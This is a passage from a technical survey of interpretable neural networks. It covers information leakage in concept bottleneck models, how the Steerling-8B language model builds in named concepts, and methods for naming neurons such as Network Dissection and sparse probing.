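In the red-wing example, telling two equally common species apart takes one bit of information. The unit provides that bit and the concept label provides none of it, so the concept-task leakage is one bit. If species A has a crest and species B doesn't, the unit also carries a bit about the concept "crest" that the "red wing" label lacks, which is inter-concept leakage. The comparison with the true labels matters because real concepts are related. Birds with a black crown usually have a black throat, so even a "black crown" unit without leakage would carry some information about the throat. Since the units take continuous values, researchers can only estimate these quantities.

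Another test needs no such estimate. Park shuffled the concept labels among the training pictures, so that each picture received the complete set of labels from another picture, and retrained the models from scratch. The shuffled labels contain no information about their new pictures, so a model whose answer depends on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. The table gives the percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a bottleneck that passes on only zeros and ones and for a label-free bottleneck.

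| Model | Real concept labels | Shuffled labels | Real labels, 50 concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 bottleneck | 62.0 | 1.0 | 64.0 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 64.8 | 65.3 | 61.2 |

Shuffling the concept labels made almost no difference to the label-free model's accuracy, so the labels were contributing very little to it. Correcting the model's concepts made it worse, as expected if the corrections overwrote leaked information. The shuffling test measures how much a design can leak when its labels are useless, but the same design might leak less with good labels.

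Skirzyński and colleagues used a test that can be run on an existing model. They replaced each unit's output with the model's own yes-or-no prediction, so that 0.75 and 0.95 both became 1. The concept predictions stay the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from removing information in the exact values. In the red-wing example, accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%. They applied the test to robot classifiers whose concepts came from automated tools. Correcting every uncertain concept had lowered the accuracy of the label-free bottleneck from 71.9% to 53.6% on one concept set, from 72.7% to 64.1% on another and from 74.2% to 68.4% on a third. Substituting the models' own predictions caused similar drops, so the corrections lowered accuracy mainly by erasing leaked information.

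A model can have a low leakage score without relying on its concepts, because the two formulas measure only the concept units, which may play no part in its answer. The energy-based bottleneck in the robot benchmark comes close to this. Until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the robot's type from the same encoding of the picture that it uses to detect the concepts. With concepts that a language model had chosen, it was right on 84.5% of robots before any correction and on 67.6% after at most one correction per robot. A design like this could score near zero on leakage because the information bypasses the concept units. Leakage scores therefore need to be read together with a test of whether the model uses its concepts, such as changing them and checking how the answer responds.

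### Remedies and their costs

Independent training does not reward leakage, because f never learns from the units' exact values. But it was less accurate than joint training in Koh's bird results, with an error of 24.0% against 19.9%.

A stricter remedy is to pass on only zeros and ones. Rounding turns 0.95 and 0.75 into the same 1, and f can no longer separate A from B. It also discards honest uncertainty, since a unit at 0.51 now counts as much as one at 0.99. Park's version keeps some of that uncertainty by drawing zeros and ones according to the units' probabilities and averaging the resulting predictions. In his main comparison, which used smaller image networks for the CIFAR datasets, the accuracy cost was slight:

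| Dataset | Probabilities passed on | Zeros and ones passed on |
|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.3% | 38.0% |

Park's own model recovers the loss by learning which concepts tend to occur together. It sorts pictures into unlabelled groups with typical combinations of concepts, such as birds that are black all over. Correcting one concept therefore updates the others. The model still passes on only zeros and ones, and with shuffled labels it stayed at chance on CIFAR-100. On the birds it reached 72.4%, and five corrections raised that to 96.9%, against 76.8% for the plain 0/1 bottleneck. These bird figures are optimistic because each species has one fixed set of concept labels, so a few correct labels can nearly identify the species.

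Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep continuous values but penalize the extra information. They point out that the usual concept loss requires a unit to contain its concept and never requires it to contain nothing else. In principle, a unit could encode the whole picture and still satisfy the loss. Their minimal concept bottleneck adds a penalty on I(Z_j; X | C_j), the information that unit Z_j carries about the picture X once the concept C_j is known. For a yes-or-no concept, with the settings they use, the penalty comes down to

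D = (u − m)² / 2

where u is the unit's average value for the picture, and m is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training also adds random noise to each unit, which blurs small differences.

The penalty pulls together the raw values of examples with the same label, which the concept loss barely does. For two red-winged birds with raw values of 3 and 6, the concept losses are 0.05 and 0.002, both too small to bring the values much closer. The penalties are 0 and 4.5, so training pushes the second value strongly toward 3. The penalty also makes corrections simpler, because a user can set the unit to 3 or −3 instead of relying on percentiles.

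The designers must choose how heavily to weight the penalty, and a unit that avoids the penalty can no longer help with anything outside its concept. This does little harm if the concepts contain everything the task requires, but otherwise every effective remedy for leakage also removes information the model needs.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are normally incomplete. For example, a model that must identify reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly if it can use only its listed concepts. Formally, a concept set is complete when I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, meaning the picture adds almost nothing about the answer once the concepts are known. Few real datasets come near this, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can list every relevant concept in advance.

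To measure the loss in accuracy, he trained models on the birds with only 22 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck, which leaks very little, identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid model, which adds 500 unnamed units to the 22 named ones, reached 73.3%. Its named units predicted their concepts almost as well as the bottleneck's, scoring 93.7 against 93.9 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

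Extra units on their own tend to make corrections useless, because f can use them instead of the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga prevented this by adding another loss term, the task loss computed with all the named units set to their true values. Corrections then improved the hybrid's accuracy. He compared the five units with the largest weights for each species in each model. On average, the hybrid and the independent model shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent models trained from different random starts. Without the extra loss term, the hybrid and the independent model shared 2.0.

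He calls leakage benign when the extra information makes up for whatever the concepts lack and the information about each concept is in the part of the model that a correction changes. He doesn't deny that leakage can do harm, for instance by letting the model rely on shortcuts.

The accuracy gain is large, but the evidence that the hybrid remains equally interpretable is weaker. The comparison of weights covers only the five largest for each species and leaves out the combined influence of hundreds of smaller ones. A user would see 22 named units but no account of what the other 500 contributed. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that the independent model's explanation is just as incomplete and its answers are far worse. The names are more reliable when the extra information is in separate, unnamed units than when it is hidden inside one called "red wing".

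The robot benchmark also supports leakage only in part. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on six types of foot and tested them on ten, with no general concept for "pointy foot". A design that represents each concept with a list of numbers, which leaves room for extra information, classified 85.8% of robots correctly, against 77.6% for the standard bottleneck. With perfect corrections it reached about 88%, which only matched an ordinary network. Its concept representations encoded the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a form that a classifier trained on the familiar ones could not use reliably.

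### Correcting only some of the concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term covers the case in which a user corrects every concept, but real users would correct only a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, proves that his two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections. A model can exactly meet the condition about where concept information sits, and meet the condition about missing information as closely as one likes, while a correction still raises its loss by any chosen amount.

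Correcting a concept unit can make the model's answer worse. Suppose an unnamed unit turns on whenever the "red wing" unit is wrong, and f has learned to reverse the "red wing" value when that happens. The model then always gets the right answer. If a user corrects "red wing", the unnamed unit stays on, and f reverses a value that is now correct.

Verghese and colleagues then tested hybrid models on the birds, using 80 sets of 50 concepts and 512 random orders of correction. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average loss slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss was higher than with no correction at least once before all 50 were corrected. The harm was greater when the concept set left out more of what distinguishes the species.

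They reduced it by adding a further penalty during training, which applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the task loss. The share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and the average worst rise in loss fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy hardly changed, at 78.1% compared with 78.2%. Both average rises are small, and the percentages of orders count any increase, however slight. But these figures are averages over many pictures, and a user who corrects two concepts on a single picture cannot tell whether the new answer is better than the old one.

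## Language models built around named concepts

A bird classifier can work with 112 named concepts, but a language model has to predict text on every subject, and its training text comes without concept labels. The largest attempt to give a language model named units is Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explained in August how it works. The model has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 33,732 named concepts. Madsen and colleagues built the names in because they distrust names that researchers attach to a finished model, and they argue that this design reduces capability only slightly.

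Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens that start out hidden, and fills in the position with the most confident prediction first. Like other language models, it scores every token in the vocabulary, and it does this at each hidden position.

### A hidden state in three parts

At each position, the transformer produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would compute the score of token y directly, as the dot product of h with that token's output weights W_y. Steerling first computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each named concept, and for each of 101,196 unnamed ones that have no labels. Every concept also has its own vector of 4,096 numbers, K_i for a named concept and U_j for an unnamed one. With k_i and u_j as the activations:

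k̂ = Σ k_i K_i

û = Σ u_j U_j

ε = h − k̂ − û

The output layer receives the sum of the three parts. Since a score is a dot product, it divides in the same way:

score of y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Suppose the concept "French cuisine" has an activation of 0.9, and the dot product of its vector with the output weights for "wine" is 2. The concept then adds 1.8 to the score of "wine". If the other named concepts add −0.3, the unnamed concepts add 1.0 and the residual ε adds 0.5, the score is 3.0. The finished model keeps only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones at each position, so each score is the sum of contributions from at most 160 concepts and the residual.

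The division is exact because the residual, ε, is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. Madsen and colleagues note that the three parts always add up to h. If someone replaced all 33,732 named vectors with random ones, the residual would absorb the difference and every score would still divide exactly. The exact division is therefore no evidence that "French cuisine" is the right name for its unit. Whether the name is right depends on the labels, on how well the unit learned them, and on what its vector does to the output.

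### Where the names come from

Guide Labs generated its list of concepts, called Atlas, largely by machine. Mistral-Small-3.1, an open language model with 24 billion parameters, tagged 44 million passages from 6.6 million documents. A passage about Pokémon, for example, received "shiny-mechanics", "how-to" and "random-generation". This produced about 14 million different tags, many of them near-synonyms.

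A smaller network then turned each tag into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and a clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. Mistral rated how well the tags in each group belonged together, and the researchers discarded about 17,000 groups with low ratings. For each remaining group, Mistral generated a name of one to six words and a one-sentence description from 50 to 100 of its tags. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. Guide Labs added about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 related to AI alignment.

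Finally, the researchers used 2.3 million of the tagged passages to train an annotator, a small network that assigns these labels to any text. The annotator then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages. Madsen and colleagues call its output "ground-truth" concept labels.

### Checks on the labels and the names

Mistral also checked the labels by rating how strongly each assigned tag or concept was present in its passage, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central).

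| What Mistral rated | Pairs of label and passage | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Its own tags | 21.3 million | 3.62 |
| Concepts derived from those tags | 12.2 million | 3.50 |
| Concepts assigned by the annotator to held-out text | 4.93 million | 2.94 |

The last row matters most, because Steerling learned from the annotator's labels. A rating of 3 means "moderately present", so the typical label names something related to the passage but not central to it. Madsen and colleagues count any rating of 2 or more as a success, although 2 can mean a surface-level mention. Human ratings of small matched samples were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's, so Mistral's ratings don't seem to have been too high. But the ratings cover only labels that the annotator assigned. Nobody counted the concepts it missed, so the ratings measure something like precision but not recall.

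A language model can also write a fluent name for a meaningless group of tags, and another run of the same model might approve it. Guide Labs therefore tested the names on people. For each concept, the researchers listed the words that are unusually common in passages with that label, ranked by

lift = (share of the word in the concept's passages) / (share of the word in all passages)

Nine people saw these lists for 100 concepts, without the machine's names. They wrote their own names and rated whether the words formed a recognizable concept. They judged the concept recognizable in 55% of their 303 responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

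In a second round, eight people rated how well various names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts, without knowing who or what had written each name. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and the names written by people averaged 3.50, even though people had written theirs from the same word lists that the raters saw, while Mistral had written its names from tags. Names taken from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them, so the raters weren't approving every plausible name.

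Still, 34 concepts are 0.1% of the library. The study also tested the names against words in labelled passages and did not use Steerling's own activations. It supports "French cuisine" as a name for a group of passages, but does not show that the French cuisine unit in Steerling responds to French cuisine.

### Training the units to match

Each label belongs to a whole passage, typically about 150 tokens of ordinary text, but the model computes activations for every token. The concept loss combines them into the probability that concept c appears at least once among the passage's hidden tokens:

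P_c = 1 − Π_t (1 − k_c,t)

If the activations for "French cuisine" on three hidden tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the passage-level probability P_c is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.928. The loss is the cross-entropy between P_c and the passage's label, averaged over all named concepts. If the passage is labelled with a concept, one high activation is enough to make the loss for that concept low. A unit that fires on "bouillabaisse" can therefore have the same loss as one that fires on a full stop in the same sentence, so the passage's label doesn't establish what the unit detects at a particular token.

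Training the model to predict tokens could also cause leakage in the named units. Madsen and colleagues limit this by replacing predictions with labels, as in Koh's independent training. Early on, the output layer always receives a version of k̂ computed from the annotator's labels. The share of substitutions falls to half by the midpoint of the main training run, and to zero during a shorter second stage that the researchers call mid-training.

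In a trial with a smaller model, this schedule had a large effect on whether the concepts' vectors matched their names. A judge rated how well each vector promoted tokens that fit its concept's name. The rating rose to about 3.7 out of 5 when the substitutions continued half of the time, but stalled near 2.6 when they stopped altogether. The model's benchmark scores were about the same either way, so good text prediction doesn't by itself keep the vectors matched to their names.

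Two further losses shape the unnamed concepts. The reconstruction loss trains û to match whatever part of h the labelled concepts leave over. The independence loss penalizes overlap between the named and unnamed parts:

L = ‖Ψᵀ Φ‖² / (d² (n − 1))

Here Φ and Ψ contain the values of k̂ and û at n positions, with their averages subtracted, and d is 4,096. The loss is zero when no number in k̂ has a linear correlation with any number in û, but the numbers can still be closely related. For example, suppose a number in k̂ is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and a number in û is always its square. Their covariance is zero, but we can tell from the second number whether the first is zero.

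The independence loss adjusts only the unnamed concepts, so it can't remove leakage from a named one, such as a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender.

The independence loss, which measures linear overlap, fell from 1.9 after the main training run to 1.5 after mid-training, then rose to 2.9 after Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version therefore has the most linear overlap of the three.

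### What the finished units detect

Steerling's concept loss of 0.002 is almost no evidence that its units detect their concepts. The annotator assigned only about eight labels per held-out passage, out of 33,732. If that rate is typical, a model that gave every concept the same small probability, without using the text, would have a loss of about 0.0023, which also rounds to 0.002.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, the post that announced the model, gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts in held-out text. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 50%. The units evidently learned a good deal about their labels. Precision could still be low, as with any rare concept. A false-firing rate of 0.1% would produce about 34 wrong concepts per passage, compared with about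 eight labelled ones.

### What the finished units do to the output

The main measure on the output side is the judge's rating of how well the tokens that each concept's vector promotes fit the concept's name. A score of 4 means that the tokens mostly fit, and 3 means that many are off-topic. The full-size model averaged 3.73 after the main training run and 3.77 after mid-training. In smaller models, the score tended to rise with the amount of training data. No loss in the main run directly rewarded this match, so the scores are evidence that the vectors tend to have the effects their names suggest. However, the judge was again Mistral, and users can't identify which names are wrong from an average over sampled concepts.

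The researchers tested this more directly by steering, which meant adding a concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers and letting the model write. In tests of 72 random concepts after the main training run, Mistral rated the concept's presence in the steered text at 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.03 without steering and 0.91 when the prompt described the concept instead. But the steered text was less fluent than the prompted text, at 0.97 against 1.59.

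For roughly a third of the concepts, the named unit stayed near zero no matter how strongly the researchers added its vector. Training had not linked the part of the model that detects these concepts to the vectors that express them. Guide Labs then trained the model to activate the injected concept and produce its typical words. After mid-training, the presence score was 1.25 and the fluency score was 1.06. The final model therefore responds to steering partly because it was trained to.

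Outside evidence is less encouraging. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used Steerling's concept controls in a medical study and concluded overall that mechanistic methods can't correct language models' errors. However, it wrongly describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, when only 8% are.

### How much passes through the named concepts

Guide Labs' headline measure of whether the model uses its concepts is called concept contribution:

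(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

The combined share for named and unnamed concepts was 0.876 for Steerling after mid-training. The scaling results don't include a separate share for the named concepts, which could account for most of the total or almost none of it.

Concept contribution also depends on the unnamed concepts. In one of the smaller trials, storing their vectors in a compressed form lowered it from about 0.90 to 0.80, although the design of the named concepts did not change. The formula also counts the size of each contribution regardless of its sign. If the named concepts add 5 to a score, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, concept contribution is 10/11, or 91%, even though the final score comes entirely from the residual.

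The announcement reports that deleting the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This suggests that the concepts provide most of what those benchmarks require, but the test again does not separate the named concepts from the unnamed ones. Deleting only the named concepts would test whether the model relies on them. Park's shuffled-label test would show whether the model's performance depends on the meanings of its concepts or only on the extra units. Madsen and colleagues do not report results for either test.

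The unnamed concepts may also be meaningful. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* scored both kinds for coherence, based partly on how concentrated and well separated they are. Scores centred around 0.35 to 0.45 for named concepts and 0.20 to 0.30 for unnamed ones, with substantial overlap. Supervision seems to improve coherence, but a user who reads only the named concepts could miss a large and partly intelligible share of what drives the output.

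### The cost in capability

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling with open models of similar size from 2023 to 2025. The table gives average scores in percent. The two columns use different sets of benchmarks, so scores aren't comparable between them.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
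| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling scores about 6 points below the average of the other five models before instruction training and about 12 points below it afterwards. Named concepts may not be the reason, since the other models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training and were trained on different data. For instance, Steerling's early results in mathematics and code were weak partly because its training data had too little of either.

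It is fairer to compare the same model trained with and without the concept layer on the same data. Madsen and colleagues did this for small models and concluded that the layer causes "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". They report the offset in the exponents that describe how fast the loss falls as computation grows. For diffusion models, the exponent was −0.053 without the concept layer and −0.072 with it, so the loss fell faster with the layer.

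Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this is less favourable than it sounds. The concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling, so part of the improvement with size comes from the layer's shrinking share. Extending the steep trend to Steerling's size predicts a loss of about 2.25, and a curve that allows for levelling off predicts 2.61, but the actual loss was 2.72. Steerling used about 250 times as much computation as the largest models in the comparison, and Guide Labs did not train a version of it without concepts. Any performance penalty from the concept layer at 8 billion parameters is therefore unmeasured, though the small models give no sign that the penalty grows with size.

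Guide Labs also trained a smaller model without the residual, which forced all information through the concepts. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short text, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual and 25% for guessing. Guide Labs kept the residual because this loss was too large, even with three unnamed concepts for every named one.

### Two smaller designs

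Earlier designs put named concepts into language models on a much smaller scale. The field has no shared benchmark for such designs, as Shani (2026) points out in *From Found to Designed*, so their results are hard to rank against Steerling's.

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck large language models in 2025. ChatGPT proposed the named concepts for particular datasets, such as "sport" and "business" for news articles. Madsen and colleagues consider such lists good but far too narrow for general text. Like Steerling, the design has an unnamed path for information that the concepts leave out. It uses adversarial training to remove concept information from that path (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*). One network is trained to recover the concepts from the path, while the path is trained to prevent this. A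 flexible enough network can catch the nonlinear overlap that Steerling's independence loss misses.

Concept layers can be added to a model that has already been trained. In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) used a six-layer text encoder with 384-dimensional hidden states and chose 100 concepts by searching Wikipedia's category graph. They obtained a direction for each concept by running a text, such as the concept's name or definition, through the encoder's early layers. A concept's activation is the dot product of its direction with the hidden state, so it measures the similarity between the encoder's representations of the input and the concept's text. No annotator has to label training data.

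If M is the matrix of the 100 directions and h the hidden state, the later layers receive

M⁺ M h

where M⁺, the pseudo-inverse of M, turns the 100 activations back into 384 numbers. There is no residual, so everything that a weighted sum of the 100 directions can't reproduce is lost. Bidusa and Markovitch then retrained the later layers to imitate the original encoder. On three datasets of news, reviews and encyclopedia entries, every version stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the original's accuracy and gave the same answer on 93% to 99% of texts. These tasks have between 2 and 14 categories, so 100 numbers leave plenty of room.

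The accuracy is little evidence that the units match their names, for much the same reason that Tapli's image classifiers worked with random strings. M⁺ M h depends only on which vectors can be made by combining the 100 directions. If someone replaced the directions for "politics" and "sport" with their sum and difference, the later layers would receive the same numbers and the accuracy would not change, but neither unit would match its old name.

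## Finding a neuron for a concept by inspecting a trained network

Most networks have no named hidden units, so anyone who wants a "cat neuron" or a "French neuron" has to search for one among the trained neurons. Either a person names the neuron after looking at what makes it fire, or the name comes from labelled data. Researchers developed most of these methods for finding and naming neurons between 2009 and 2023. Language models now write many of the descriptions, though often from the same kinds of evidence.

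### Looking at the strongest responses

The simplest method is to run the network on a large collection of inputs, sort them by a neuron's activation, and look at the top ten or twenty. If they all show lamps, the researcher names the neuron "lamp". *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version that used the top 60 pictures and counted a neuron as an object detector if more than 75% of them showed the same thing.

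A photograph of a lamp may also contain a table and a patch of warm light, and the neuron might be detecting either. Researchers can instead construct a picture that drives the neuron as high as possible. Feucht and Bau trace this idea to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan, which defines the picture as

x* = argmax h(x), over all pictures x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the neuron's activation on picture x. Fixing the picture's norm, ‖x‖, at ρ stops the search from raising the activation just by making every pixel stronger. The search starts from a random picture, computes how changing each pixel would affect the activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats the last two steps. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the search produced lines and curves for neurons in early layers and whole digits for neurons in late layers.

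One way to study a neuron is to search for the image that activates it most. In networks that classify photographs, this search often produces noise that nobody can interpret. Gale and colleagues therefore searched only among pictures that an image generator can make. These pictures are easier to interpret, but some of what people recognize in them may come from the generator rather than the neuron.

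They made 100 such pictures for each of about 3,300 units in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and asked volunteers whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. The output units served as a check because the class each one represents was known. For 59% of the output units, at least 80% of the volunteers saw something in common, and what they named almost always matched the class. In the two hidden layers tested, only 3% to 4% of neurons reached that level of agreement. The volunteers had to answer no if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture, so the low figures don't rule out neurons that detect those.

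### Matching neurons to labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human viewer with a dataset called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, and most of its labels mark individual pixels. The method applies to filters, the "neurons" of an image network, and has four steps:

1. Run the network on every picture and record the filter's activation at each position.
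2. Choose a threshold that the filter exceeds at 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels M with the pixels L that carry each concept's label.

The comparison uses intersection over union:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The filter takes the name of the concept with the highest IoU, provided that this is above 0.04.

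Suppose the pictures contain 1,000,000 pixels, of which 20,000 show water. The threshold marks 5,000 pixels, and 4,000 of those show water. The union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 4,000 = 21,000 pixels, so the IoU is 4,000 / 21,000, or about 0.19. The filter's precision is 80% and its recall is 20%.

An overlap of 962 pixels would lift the IoU above 0.04. The filter would then count as a "water" detector even though 81% of the pixels it marks show something else. Even if all 5,000 marked pixels showed water, the IoU in this example would be at most 0.25, because the threshold marks far fewer pixels than the water covers. A low score can therefore come from the threshold as well as from a poor match.

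*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the 0.04 cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained. It adds that only a small fraction of units pass it even in ResNet, the network with the largest number of distinct matches. Bau and colleagues had found that other cut-offs changed the number of named units but not the ranking of networks.

They also asked people to judge the names given to neurons in a version of AlexNet that classifies scenes. The second column of the table gives the number of neurons for which people had agreed on a description. The third gives the share of those neurons for which raters accepted the name from Network Dissection, and the last gives the accepted neurons as a share of the whole layer.

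| Layer | Neurons people could interpret | Names accepted | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 37% | 22% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 56% | 28% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 54% | 35% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 59% | 40% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 71% | 54% |

By this standard, the method could name about half of the neurons in the last of these layers and a fifth of those in the first. The raters saw only the 15 pictures that drew the strongest responses from each neuron, so they judged the names' precision only for strong responses. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the last layer, raters accepted 75% of the names for objects but only 39% of those for textures.

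The names are also limited to Broden's vocabulary. The method labelled one filter "chequered" where people saw windows. CLIP-Dissect later loosened this limit by using CLIP to match pictures with ordinary English words. Retraining a network can also make a name wrong. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object classifier on scenes, only 139 of the 256 filters in its last convolutional layer kept their concepts, and a filter that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls.

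Network Dissection also gave evidence that single neurons are worth naming. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to a layer's 256 filters, making each new unit a mixture of the old ones. The layer still contained the same information, but the number of distinct concepts its units matched fell by 80%. If concepts lay equally along every direction, the rotation would not have changed that number.

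### Removing the named units

A match between a filter and labelled pixels doesn't show that the network uses the filter. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested whether VGG-16, a larger scene classifier, uses its matching filters. They marked the top 1% of positions instead of 0.5%, and used a second network to label the pixels.

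Overall accuracy can hide a neuron's role, because removing the neuron may affect some classes more than others. For the class "ski resort", the four filters whose removal lowered accuracy most had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four lowered the accuracy of telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the 20 most important filters lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scene types fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing one unit lowered a scene classifier's overall accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points, but the loss was uneven across classes.

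The ski resort test is good evidence that the network uses these filters, but weaker evidence that their names are accurate, since removing a filter for white surfaces could have caused similar damage. The researchers' experiment on an image generator tests the names more directly. They picked the 20 units that best matched trees in generated pictures of churches and set those units to zero. The area covered by trees fell by 53%, and the generator filled the gaps with plausible walls and windows. Turning on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings, but almost never to trees or sky. The units therefore had roughly the effects their names suggested, though those effects depended on the surroundings.

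Bau and colleagues also tested a filter they had named "airplane" on new ImageNet photographs. With a single threshold, it separated the two airplane classes from the other classes with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on everything else) of 85.6%. If the filter was equally accurate on both, then in a set of pictures where 0.2% showed airplanes, only about 1% of the pictures that activated it would show one. The filter carries information about airplanes, but its activation alone is poor evidence that one is present.

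### Names with AND, OR and NOT

A one-word name may be too simple to describe what a neuron responds to. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for logical formulas instead. Their method scores each concept by IoU and keeps the best ten. It then combines those with further concepts using AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a set length.

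One filter in a scene classifier matched "water" with an IoU of 0.14. The formula "water OR river" raised this to 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" raised it to 0.16. The change was more informative for another filter, which Network Dissection had named "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-term formula covering tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds scored 0.17.

Across the 512 filters in the layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten terms. Some improvement was inevitable, because the longer search can always return the single-concept answer. Mu and Andreas therefore read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen filters. They judged that 69% of these filters responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% to at least some unrelated ones. A formula can look incoherent because the dataset lacks the right word.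 For example, a filter for vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label, was described as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

The share of polysemantic filters is for one ResNet-18 model from 2020. Cammarata's 2026 results on InceptionV1 suggest that such figures can vary greatly between architectures.

Mu and Andreas applied the same search to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Some of its neurons followed crude rules, such as firing when the first sentence contained "man" and the second didn't. The better a formula matched a neuron, the less accurate the network tended to be on inputs that activated that neuron (correlation −0.60). In the scene classifier, the correlation was positive (0.31). A neuron with a clear name can therefore be a sign that the network relies on a shortcut.

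### Searching for the neuron that best predicts a label

Unlike the methods described so far, which start with a neuron, sparse probing starts with a concept and searches for a matching neuron. It uses linear probes like those Koh and colleagues fitted to an ordinary network, but limits each probe to a few neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for over 100 concepts in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

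To find a French neuron, researchers labelled passages by language and averaged each neuron's activation over each passage. They shortlisted the neurons whose averages differed most between French and other text, and chose the one that best predicted the label. The resulting classifier, or probe, uses a threshold on that neuron's activation to decide whether text is French. They then measured its precision, recall and F1 on text they had not used in the search.

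A neuron that fires only on French nouns could still score well on averages, so Gurnee and colleagues also recorded the chosen neuron's activation on every token. It fired on French text of all kinds and rarely elsewhere, although French names in other languages could activate it. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, setting this one to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other languages. In the largest, which has about 524,000, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Precision, recall and intervention support calling it a French neuron, but larger models seem to depend less on any single neuron.

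Precision and recall can also help correct a neuron's name. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron detects something broader than the label, or several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests something narrower. In one case, a probe picked out neurons for the names of athletes in particular sports. These neurons fired on most words about the sport, except the "hockey" neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada.

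High scores can still mislead if the test data contain few of the relevant alternatives. One neuron predicted the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but fewer than half of all its firings were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which made up such a small share of the random non-title text in the test data that they hardly affected the score.

### Names from a knowledge base

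Concept induction draws on a much larger vocabulary than Broden's. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, in *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, used a hierarchy of about 2 million categories from Wikipedia to name the 64 neurons in a late layer of a scene classifier. For each neuron, they collected the pictures on which it reached at least 80% of its highest activation and those on which it reached at most 20%. A logic program then looked for a category that fitted the objects in the first set of pictures and not those in the second. Its score was

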